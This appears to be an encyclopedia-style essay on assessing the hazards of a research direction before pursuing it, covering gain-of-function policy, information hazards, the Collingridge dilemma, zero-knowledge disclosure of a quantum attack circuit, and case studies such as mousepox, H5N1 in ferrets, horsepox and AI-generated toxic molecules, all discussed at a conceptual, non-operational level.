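# Assessing the Hazards of a Research Direction Before Exploring It

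## What does it mean to judge a line of research before pursuing it?

Assessing the hazards of research in advance means deciding whether, and how far, scientific or technical work should proceed before its results are known. Funders, laboratories and governments do this routinely, and most proposals are easy to decide. The decision is hard when the work might produce something very harmful and nobody can tell how likely that is without doing some of the work.

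All three answers appear in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work likely enough to make a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways, with serious consequences for society. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Work that could potentially lead to one of the listed outcomes may go ahead only after an independent body has reviewed it, and with changes to the experiments that avoid the prohibited result. Most other work inside the United States needs only a written statement from the lead scientist that it fits neither description.

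These categories depend on results that do not exist yet, so somebody has to guess what the results will be. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. Outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

Refusing to pursue research can also do harm. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology objected that prohibition carries its own risk, because some of the research helps detect, prevent and treat illness. Segal would rather see the country invest in safe facilities and training.

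### The basic terms

A *research direction* is a line of inquiry with a shared aim, made up of many possible experiments or calculations. The study of antibiotic resistance, for example, includes hospital surveys, comparisons of bacterial genomes, computer models and, most dangerously, laboratory work that makes a bacterium harder to treat. Few people would stop the whole direction because of its most dangerous experiment, but it would be just as careless to approve all of it because most of it is harmless. Much of the difficulty is in choosing how large a piece of work to judge at once.

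A *gate* is a point at which work may not continue until someone has judged its hazards. The grant decision is a familiar example, but a gate can also come in the middle of a project. Under the US policy, scientists who see that their funded work may meet the prohibited description must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. This rule depends on scientists noticing the problem, and WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work could be misused.

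A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, and the *risk* is how likely and how large that harm is. A dangerous virus in a locked freezer and the same virus on an open bench are one hazard with two different risks. Analysts often multiply the two parts. *Pathogen Security* (2015), a paper on laboratory rules, takes this definition from the International Organization for Standardization:

risk = probability × harm

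An accident that has one chance in 1,000 of happening in a given year and would infect 100 people has an expected toll of 0.1 infections a year. An accident with one chance in ten million that would infect a million people has the same expected toll. The second estimate deserves much less trust, because accident records can support a probability of one in 1,000 but no laboratory has a record long enough to support one in ten million. If the true chance of the second accident is a hundred times higher, its expected toll is 10 infections a year. The US wording largely excludes this second kind of risk because it sets aside highly unlikely outcomes.

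*Dual-use research* is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (2021), which presents a screening tool for life scientists, gives the example of yeast that converts sugar into opiates, a result of interest to both drug makers and people who want to make heroin at home. It is hard to say which research falls outside this category. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that even a finding about how a common medicine works could help someone trying to defeat that medicine.

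The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or let someone cause it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several forms. The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard. The idea alone that nuclear fission could drive a bomb is an idea hazard, since a capable team could work out the details for itself. A warning can create an attention hazard by singling out the most potent of the many ways to do damage, which shortens the search for someone who wants to do harm, even if every fact in the warning was already public. Bostrom adds that demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try to repeat it.

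### Three places where danger can lie

A proposal can be dangerous because of what may happen during the experiment, what the experiment will produce, or what people will learn from it. An assessor needs different evidence in each case.

Accidents during an experiment, such as a technician inhaling a virus or a reaction running out of control, are the easiest hazards to quantify. The assessor estimates how often people and equipment fail, how many people a failure would expose, and how far the harm would spread. In the mid-2010s, the US National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess experiments that alter influenza viruses and coronaviruses. For accidents, Casagrande (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, proposed quantitative modelling of the probability and consequences of each event that could start an outbreak. Sometimes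 there are no data for such models. When physicists were building new particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN, a few experts thought it worth asking whether the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, a risk that records of past laboratory accidents could not help estimate.

An organism or a device outlasts the experiment that produced it. It can escape, someone can steal it, or its owner can use it. So the assessor has to study the product itself, checking whether it survives outside the laboratory, whether it copies itself, and whether any treatment or defence works against it. Self-copying matters most, because the assessor can then predict very little about the harm from the amount that gets out.

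The assessor also has to consider people who might deliberately misuse what the research produces, and accident statistics don't help with that. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* (2019) explains that there are few past attacks to count, that future attackers may not resemble earlier ones, and that outsiders can rarely judge an attacker's intent and skill. Analysts in US homeland security therefore break the problem into the threat, the vulnerability of the target and the consequences. Gryphon's study also used different methods for accidents and attacks. Casagrande (2016) presented its accident assessment as quantitative and its security assessment as only "semi-quantitative", a label for methods that rank or score dangers when no firm probability can be given.

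Knowledge is the hardest of the three to assess because it can spread without a physical carrier and nobody can recall it. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) explains that the standard formula would require a reviewer to estimate the probability that unspecified people will use a given finding to build some unspecified destructive capability at some unspecified time, and then the expected consequences, but no one can make either estimate.

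Lewis and colleagues offer comparative questions that a reviewer may be able to answer. How much does the finding add to what is already widely available? If an attacker would need several pieces of knowledge, how many are still missing, and is this one the hardest to discover? Can the finding replace money, equipment or skill that an attacker lacks? Will falling prices make it more useful in five years than it is today? The answers depend on who the attackers are. A sophisticated state could probably make an easy discovery on its own, so publication gives it little. If the worry is a large number of unskilled people, many of them might never make even an easy discovery without help.

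Lewis and colleagues also hold that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. One of their own cases complicates this advice. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and with the journal's consent they kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases. This kept the sequence from potential attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that might have developed a treatment. It also made the hazard harder to assess. When other groups received the strain and tested it, their results contradicted the original report, both on how different the sequence was and on whether antitoxins worked.

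Official schemes classify risks in similar but not identical ways. *Unmet Expectations* (2025), a survey of life scientists, follows the World Health Organization in separating accidental release, deliberate misuse of biological material and the sharing of information that helps others do harm. These categories are based on cause, so the same organism falls under biosafety if it leaks and under biosecurity if someone steals it. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) has separate parts on accidents, intentional acts against the laboratory, misuse of information, and benefits.

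The division matters in practice because a rule designed for one kind of danger can miss another. The US policy of 2026 counts information hazards among the relevant harms. Yet it does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design novel biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The full restrictions begin when someone proposes to create the agent, which is too late if the whole danger of a research direction lies in the design.

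### The Collingridge dilemma

The classic account of why technology is hard to steer is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about those effects and be able to change the technology. Early in its life, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

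Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908, when nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol, its makers could have changed almost anything about it. Seventy years later everyone could see the damage, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

Collingridge had little faith in better prediction and recommended decisions that people can easily correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his test for such a decision, which is that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the harm it does is small and soon put right. In practice this favours small units, low fixed costs and several options kept open. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and a planner who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it.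 If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Planners therefore need some prediction first, and Croy thinks they can usually get it. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than their predecessors could about the petrol car in 1908.

Later experience supports Croy on this point. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of regulation and finds that many new technologies did harm through emissions and waste whose behaviour scientists already understood. Regulators could act on such risks without understanding everything about the technology. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace the dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and the power to act, and note that Collingridge was not very specific about what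 "early" and "late" mean.

In Collingridge's account, society loses control over a technology by waiting but gains knowledge, because the effects appear as people use it. Delaying an experiment that may itself be dangerous doesn't necessarily bring that knowledge. Other work may provide it, but if only the experiment can answer the question, a year of waiting leaves the decision no better informed. And if the danger lies in the organism the experiment creates or the result it yields, running the experiment may itself cause harm. In 2011, virologists who wanted to know whether a lethal bird flu could become contagious among mammals found out by making a version that was.

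The contrast is partly one of degree, because people also learned about smog from cars that were already producing it. But smog built up over decades, and engineers could clean up the cars afterwards. *Social Control of Technological Risks* limits this pattern of late but successful regulation to cases where nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly. A self-spreading organism or a published finding that shows others how to do damage may not meet that condition. Collingridge's own remedy then fails too, because the first mistake may be impossible to correct.

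Control also changes differently. It declined slowly with the car, but with research it is very strong at the start, when a funder can decline a grant, a government can declare a moratorium, and the specialists are few enough to argue the matter out among themselves. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the early gene-splicing experiments of the 1970s and the colliders in this class, with knowledge at its weakest and control at its strongest. In both cases experts assessed the danger, the work went ahead and no catastrophe followed. The article leaves open whether the assessments were sound or everyone was lucky. Most of that control disappears as soon as a result is out. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt to suppress a result can even draw attention to it, by showing bad actors which approach the experts fear. They conclude that when the problem is foreseeable, the time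 to judge such work is before scientists do it.

### The available responses

People who face this decision can combine several methods, which differ in how much they can reveal about a hazard and how much of that hazard they create in the process. In *anticipatory review*, a panel judges the proposal before the work is funded or begins. *Theory-only investigation* replaces the experiment with calculation, models and existing data. In *staged exploration*, researchers approach the possible danger in limited steps, measuring and deciding again after each one. *Delay* postpones the irreversible step in the hope that better knowledge or defences will arrive from elsewhere. In *forecasting*, people, and more recently AI systems, estimate how likely the harmful outcome is. Review panels and funders can use these estimates, which raises the question of how often such estimates have been right.

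## Why can finding out whether an idea is dangerous require producing it?

The most direct way to test whether a dangerous result exists is to produce it, and by then the danger exists too. This is why people need review, theory, small steps, delay and forecasting, which are all attempts to judge a research direction without first creating the harm.

Cryptography offers a simple example. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key so that only someone with the key can read it. An attacker could try every possible key, so designers make the number of keys far too large for that. The cipher is weak if some method recovers keys or messages with much less work than trying every key. A bank that wants to know whether its cipher is weak will normally ask experts to attack it. An expert who succeeds has shown that the cipher is weak, but now also has a working method for reading the bank's messages.

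### The argument step by step

Calling a research direction dangerous means claiming that at least one of its possible results could do serious harm and that somebody could reach that result. Logicians call this an existence claim, and the usual way to prove one is to give an example. For a cipher, the example is an attack that works, and for a virus, it may be the altered virus itself. Whoever has the example also has the *enabling knowledge*, meaning knowledge that would let someone cause the harm. So if an example is the only acceptable proof, nobody can confirm the danger until somebody has produced the example.

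Calling a research direction safe means claiming that none of its possible results is harmful, and no single example can prove that. If researchers search for a harmful result and find none, the claim gains support, but a later search may find one.

How much a failed search should reassure people depends on how good the search was. Suppose a cipher is as likely as not to be weak, and a team of attackers would find an existing weakness 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the cipher is weak falls from 50% to about 17%:

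(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

A second failed search would lower it to about 4% if the second team had an independent 80% chance of success. But teams that learned the same methods tend to overlook the same things, in which case the second failure adds little evidence. HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, had been open to public study since 2022. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the company's researchers found with an AI model and that significantly weakens HAWK.

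Much of the internet's security rests on failed searches of this kind. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, writes that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions". Cryptographers respond by searching harder for attacks. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence in a system has to come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not merely from the absence of attacks. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They gave much the same reason for their testing, and withheld the methods.

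A working example is also the easiest kind of evidence to check. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) contrasts the HAWK attack, which runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, with a subtler speed-up that Anthropic found against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers keys, but experts have to check the reasoning behind the AES result. Even a computer-verified proof is only as good as the statement it proves. People who do not trust each other will therefore tend to ask for the working example, which is the most dangerous form of evidence.

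### Popper and Arrow

Two older arguments, one from philosophy and one from economics, describe related obstacles.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against theories that claim to predict the course of history. History depends partly on what people come to know, and nobody can know a future discovery today without having already made it. Popper argued that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results in advance, because once it has worked them out, it already has them.

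A reviewer who could say exactly which genetic changes would make an animal virus contagious in people would already have the hazardous finding, and the experiment would add little. But reviewers seldom need that much detail. Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a future discovery, but not forecasting its general kind. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes a quantum attack on cryptography that needs far fewer computing resources than earlier ones, and presents it as the continuation of a long history of gradual improvement. Anyone who followed that history could expect a more efficient attack without knowing how it would work. Similarly, in biology, after Australian scientists made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, colleagues at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable.

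Researchers who can predict what kind of result they will get may still not know how large it will be, and sometimes the decision depends on size. A bank has to start replacing its cipher now if it will be broken in three years, but can take its time if the cipher will last another thirty.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a different obstacle in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he sees it, but by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Similarly, a safety reviewer who has to read a dangerous result to judge it becomes one more person who has it.

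The comparison is loose, though. Once Arrow's buyer has seen the information, he has no reason to pay for it, so the sale fails. A reviewer bound to secrecy can read the result, judge it and keep quiet, and one more trustworthy person knowing it is a much smaller problem than publication. Sellers can also get around Arrow's problem. An inventor can demonstrate a machine without opening the casing. Similarly, a reviewer can sometimes observe what a result does without learning how it works, or rely on an AI system that reads the material and returns only a verdict.

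A technique that lets reviewers judge a finished result without seeing it would solve Arrow's problem, which arises after the discovery. It would not solve Popper's problem, which arises before the discovery, because somebody would still have to produce the result for reviewers to judge.

### Verdicts that need no dangerous example

The argument from existence claims fails when something other than an example can show whether the dangerous thing is possible. Sometimes a known law of nature is enough. For example, conservation of energy rules out a bomb that releases more energy than its fuel contains, so nobody has to try building one to check.

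A cipher can also be proved safe mathematically. In the 1940s Claude Shannon showed that if a key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused, the scrambled text gives an eavesdropper no information about what the message says, so searching for attacks could add nothing to the proof. The proof holds only under those conditions. Soviet intelligence reused some of its key pages during the Second World War, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

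In other cases, the thing being assessed belongs to a class already known to be harmful. A cipher with a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and a computer that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes, so people can tell the cipher is weak without breaking it. Saying so gives attackers almost no help, because trying every key is a well-known attack. Chemists reason similarly when they recognise a proposed compound as a relative of known nerve agents, but with less certainty, because members of one chemical family can differ greatly in toxicity.

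A *non-constructive proof* shows that something exists without producing it. RSA, a common form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, but proving that a number has such factors is easy. By a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, if an odd number *p* is prime, then 2 to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 91 the remainder is 64:

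2⁹⁰ = 91 × (some whole number) + 64

So 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run this kind of test almost instantly on a number hundreds of digits long, while no published method lets ordinary computers find the factors in a reasonable time.

Proofs like this are rare for real hazards, and they can also be too weak to help. A *hash function* condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and attackers want to find two files with the same fingerprint. Such pairs must exist for every hash function, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so proving that they exist doesn't help anyone choose between two functions. The choice depends on whether anyone can find a pair with a practical amount of computation, and to learn that, cryptographers usually have to search for a method themselves.

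### Proving that an attack exists without showing it

Cryptographers in the 1980s invented a more general tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets one person convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

One of the simplest versions uses a map. A prover claims to have coloured a complicated map with only three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince a checker without revealing the colouring. They proceed like this:

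1. The prover secretly swaps the colours around, for example by making everything red blue, everything blue green and everything green red. The colouring is still valid. The prover then covers each country with a lid and can no longer change what is underneath.
2. The checker picks any one border.
3. The prover lifts the lids on the two countries that share it, and the checker sees whether their colours differ.
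4. They cover the map again, with a fresh random swap, and repeat.

If the prover is bluffing, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 30 borders, a checker who picks one at random has at least a 1 in 30 chance of catching the bluff in each round. The chance of the bluff going undetected for 500 rounds is at most (29/30)⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 23 million. The checker learns nothing about the colouring, because each round shows only two different colours in random order, and the fresh swap prevents the checker from combining information across rounds. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a zero-knowledge proof is possible for any proof that somebody can verify, including a demonstration that a cipher is weak.

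Google tried this in March 2026 with a new result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break it using Peter Shor's algorithm. No such machine exists yet, so defenders want to know how large it would have to be. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported a circuit, or sequence of quantum operations, that needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum information) and 90 million resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates. They estimated that, under standard assumptions about hardware, a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run it in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of physical qubits needed were about 20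 times higher.

The researchers did not want to give attackers the circuit, but the owners of vulnerable systems needed a warning. They also feared that an estimate without evidence could damage public confidence in cryptocurrencies. So they withheld the circuit and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had it.

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains how the proof worked. Google fed its secret circuit into a public program, which ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and operations. Other software then generated a proof that the program had run to the end without an error. Suppose a much simpler program adds two secret numbers and prints 5. With a proof of this kind, a checker can confirm that the program produced 5 but cannot tell whether the numbers were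 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

The proof covers less than the headline result. The program tested only the addition of two points on the curve, which Shor's algorithm uses repeatedly. The estimates of machine size and running time depend on ordinary engineering arguments that readers have to judge for themselves.

The program also had bugs. About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits used them to produce a "proof" that passed Google's own checker, for a circuit with no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts.

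### What the proof gave away

Google's researchers had to design the circuit before they could prove anything about it, so the zero-knowledge proof limited who learned the design but did not prevent its creation. The secrecy also did not last long, because in June 2026 *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented a design with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

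Gidney (2026), who had found the improvement at Google, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team never expected it to stay secret through the year. An earlier Google paper on a different quantum algorithm had already explained the main trick, and Schrottenloher made the connection within about two months. This makes it hard to say how much the announcement contributed.

Gidney thinks announcements of this kind will usually fail anyway. Announcing a solution but withholding it attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that a little publicity could multiply the number working on it. Knowing that a solution exists also helps them. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. By September a public contest to improve the same kind of circuit was under way, and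 Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, credit several of the key advances to participants working with AI agents. Justin Drake, one of the organisers, also co-wrote Google's paper.

The published numbers also made the search easier. Trail of Bits compared them with older designs and worked out, without seeing the circuit, which part of the calculation Google must have made more efficient. Google could have given vaguer figures, but then defenders would have had less to plan with.

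Gidney's last objection is that the proof reveals who has the secret, and so who could be threatened for it. Gidney now favours open publication, whereas Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams to copy Google's approach. Gidney has the better argument on the evidence of this case. Google's target for replacing vulnerable cryptography is 2029, and two months of secrecy is a small part of the time until then. A secret might last longer in a field where fewer people could rediscover it and the main idea had not already been published.

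### How far the verdict overlaps with the enabling knowledge

A verdict can reveal very little of the enabling knowledge or nearly all of it. The elliptic-curve case shows several stages in between:

| Information released | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A large enough quantum computer would break the system | They should replace it eventually | A reason to want the machine |
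| A circuit exists that needs at most 1,200 logical qubits | They should replace it sooner | A target, and confidence that the search will succeed |
| Which part of the calculation became cheaper | Little more | A much shorter search |
| The full circuit | They can check the estimate themselves | Everything except the machine |

In Bostrom's terms, the top row is an idea hazard and the bottom row is a data hazard. Google's announcement, in the second row, added an attention hazard because it directed people to one promising problem among many. Defenders got most of what they needed from that row, and the later rows are more useful to attackers.

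How much a disclosure matters depends on what else an attacker still needs. Lewis and colleagues point out that the hardest thing to obtain may be a broadly useful invention or a practical skill that no paper fully conveys. For the quantum attack, it is the quantum computer needed to run it. Bischoff puts the record as of July 2026 at just under 100 logical qubits, so nobody could carry out the attack today, even with the complete circuit.

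Lewis and colleagues note that only something like a large state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, while a single person could exploit a vulnerability in a banking program. If a bank announces that a particular page of its website has a serious flaw, a skilled attacker may need only an afternoon to work out the details. Sometimes the hardest part of a project is believing that it can work, and in that case just confirming that the idea is dangerous gives away the most important information.

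An assessor can't count the missing pieces without knowing what they are. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, point out that a proper risk assessment may require classified information that ordinary scientists cannot see. A government can solve this by bringing together people with the right clearances and expertise, but that group may then hold more of the pieces than anyone did before.

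### How the question draws attention

Even asking whether something is dangerous can create an attention hazard. When respected experts publicly ask whether one particular method could cause a catastrophe, they draw attention to it, whatever they conclude.

Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought such weapons useful, and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Both got a motive and a direction from this attention. Japan also had the resources of a state, and used its weapons in the Second World War. Al-Qaeda lacked most of what else it needed, and its programme led to no known attack. Two cases can't show how often attention to a danger has this effect, because warnings that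 inspire nobody and attacks that warnings prevent both go unrecorded.

Institutions can attract less notice by asking the same screening question of every proposal, since a special inquiry into one technique singles it out. Assessors can also ask about a broad class of work and keep the most worrying example to themselves. But when assessors share less, fewer people can correct a mistake. For example, Trail of Bits found the errors in Google's program because Google had published it.

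## What was learned when researchers proved a danger by creating it?

Since 2000, researchers have several times proved that something dangerous was possible by making it or designing it in some detail, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by accident. Whether the work was worthwhile depends on what they were trying to learn, what they showed, whether anyone could have predicted the result, and how much it helped the doctors, engineers and governments who protect people from such dangers.

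### Mousepox

Around the end of the 1990s, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw in Canberra hoped to control mice, a serious pest in Australia, by engineering a mousepox virus that would spread among them and make them infertile. The altered virus killed them instead. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that it killed even mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and mice that had been recently vaccinated. *Dual-use decision making* puts the deaths at 100% of the vaccinated mice and 60% of the genetically resistant mice.

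Mousepox does not infect people, but its relative smallpox killed more people in the twentieth century than all the wars combined. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and the vaccine is still the main protection if anyone brings it back. Jackson and Ramshaw realised that a change like the one they had made to mousepox might make smallpox more dangerous. Their experiment did not show that it would, because a change that helps a virus overcome immunity in mice may not do the same in people.

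The researchers published in 2001, after much discussion. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could become. There were also stories of researchers who got an alarming result, threw away their virus stocks and published nothing, which, if true, left the next laboratory without warning. Critics thought that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger people.

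Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, who worked at the same institution, thought nobody should have attempted the experiment. They argued in a letter, *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001), that existing knowledge pointed to the result. They were writing after the result was known, when it is much easier to pick out the relevant findings. But those findings were available before the experiment, and a specialist in immunity to poxviruses might have noticed the problem if asked. Jackson and Ramshaw were trying to make a contraceptive, so they had less reason to ask how deadly the virus might become.

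The government and the two critics could both be right. If competent scientists could miss a danger that specialists could see, a published warning from the specialists would have helped other laboratories without anyone making the virus. But nobody wrote one, and it would probably have had less effect than a report that vaccinated mice had died.

Lewis and colleagues report that other experts thought the paper had helped the security field, because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs. It is hard to say how much of that work depended on the paper. Later in 2001, somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five, which gave governments another strong reason to prepare for biological attacks.

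### Bird flu in ferrets

The H5N1 influenza virus kills many of the people it infects, but it has rarely spread from one person to another. By 2011 it had been infecting people for more than a decade, and some virologists doubted that it could ever spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in the United States and Japan, tested whether it could by using ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do.

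In September 2011, Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his group had produced a version of the virus that spread between ferrets. Kawaoka reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. Fouchier's group later reported that none of the ferrets that caught its virus through the air had died, so the experiment had not produced a virus that was both airborne and reliably lethal.

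Even a much weakened H5N1 could cause a terrible pandemic. Lewis and colleagues cite WHO figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, or about 53%. The true rate is probably lower, because people with mild infections often go untested. But the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people, although its fatality rate was about 2.5%.

The dispute over publication began after the experiments were finished. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. A WHO meeting in February, attended mostly by virologists, favoured full publication.

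In March the American board considered revised papers and changed its advice, supporting publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing. Both papers appeared by the end of June. The board had been able to decide only who should read the details, not whether anyone should do the experiments. The United States later introduced reviews of such research before funding it.

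Biologists could not have settled the question by theory in 2011. Every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, which suggested that the danger was real, but no natural strain had all of them. Biologists could not confidently predict the combined effect from the separate mutations.

In Undark's 2025 podcast *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous*, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall describes a similar problem. Suppose a virus has jumped into a new species and might spread to other animals, perhaps including people. Scientists could test whether it can adapt to their cells, but if it did, the experiment would have extended the virus's range. Casadevall offers this as a thought experiment and does not advocate doing it.

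Supporters of the ferret experiments said that knowing the mutations would help surveillance teams recognise a dangerous strain in birds. This benefit is real but limited, because a natural strain might become contagious through different mutations, and ferrets are only an approximate guide to people. The United States was already taking the threat seriously before the experiments, having stockpiled H5N1 vaccine since the mid-2000s.

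### Horsepox

In 2017 news came out that David Evans, Ryan Noyce and their colleagues at the University of Alberta had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, without a natural sample. Horsepox does not cause disease in people. Evans told Biopharma-Reporter (*Recreated pox virus may yield vaccines and expression systems say scientists*, 2017) that he was interested in its place in the history of vaccination, since the virus in the smallpox vaccine may have come from cows infected with horsepox. The team also hoped the work would lead to better vaccines and better ways to manufacture proteins.

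The researchers also saw their work as a demonstration. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans call their horsepox virus the largest virus anyone had assembled, and conclude that probably no viral pathogen is beyond the reach of synthetic biology. This means that destroying the last laboratory stocks of smallpox would not guarantee that the virus was gone for good.

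Few experts needed to see horsepox synthesized to believe that someone could recreate smallpox. Other scientists had built poliovirus in 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. Poxviruses are much larger, so success was not certain, but advisers to WHO had already concluded in 2015 that recreating smallpox was possible.

Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, objected that publishing the horsepox work lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox, and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* found less cause for concern, because misusing the paper would take great technical ability and practical knowledge that is hard to learn from a text, which rules out many potential attackers. Scientists had originally developed the tools for the vaccine virus, and horsepox is more similar to that virus than to smallpox,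 so an attacker might also have more problems to solve.

But according to the same assessment, an experienced attacker would solve those problems given more time and money. The two sides therefore agree that the paper helps skilled people but disagree about how much that matters. The paper matters most to a capable group that was unsure whether the project could succeed, because a large state could probably have done the work anyway and an amateur still could not do it.

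Defenders gained less from the work. The company that funded the research went on to develop a candidate vaccine from horsepox, but Europe had already licensed a safer smallpox vaccine in 2013. Policymakers got a vivid warning about synthetic viruses, but they could have gotten it from the advisers' report without anyone creating a new poxvirus.

### Toxic molecules that nobody made

Researchers can also demonstrate a danger without making the dangerous thing. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to search for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that works on chemical and biological threats invited the company to speak about how people might misuse such technology. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, describes what happened when company scientists directed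 their software towards toxic compounds.

In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' criteria. Some were known chemical warfare agents that had not been in its training data, and it predicted that some of the new molecules would be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. A molecule predicted to be toxic may turn out to be fairly harmless or impossible to manufacture, so the experiment did not establish that the software had found a better weapon. But the known agents on the list suggest that its predictions were not random.

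The result was easy to foresee once somebody asked, because software that recognises toxic molecules well enough to avoid them can probably also find them. Yet the company's scientists wrote that they had never thought about this before the invitation. Their paper was a useful warning to other chemists who hadn't thought about it either.

The demonstration probably gave attackers little help, because effective nerve agents are already well known and making them safely is difficult. The scientists recognised that some danger remained, because they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again.

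### Botulinum toxin H

The botulinum case of 2013 went wrong in the opposite direction. Scientists in California found, rather than created, a toxin they called H while investigating a case of botulism in an infant. The journal agreed to let them withhold the toxin's genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available.

That reason also supported sharing the sequence, at least with selected laboratories, which would need it to develop an antitoxin. About two years later, other laboratories reported that an existing antitoxin worked after all.

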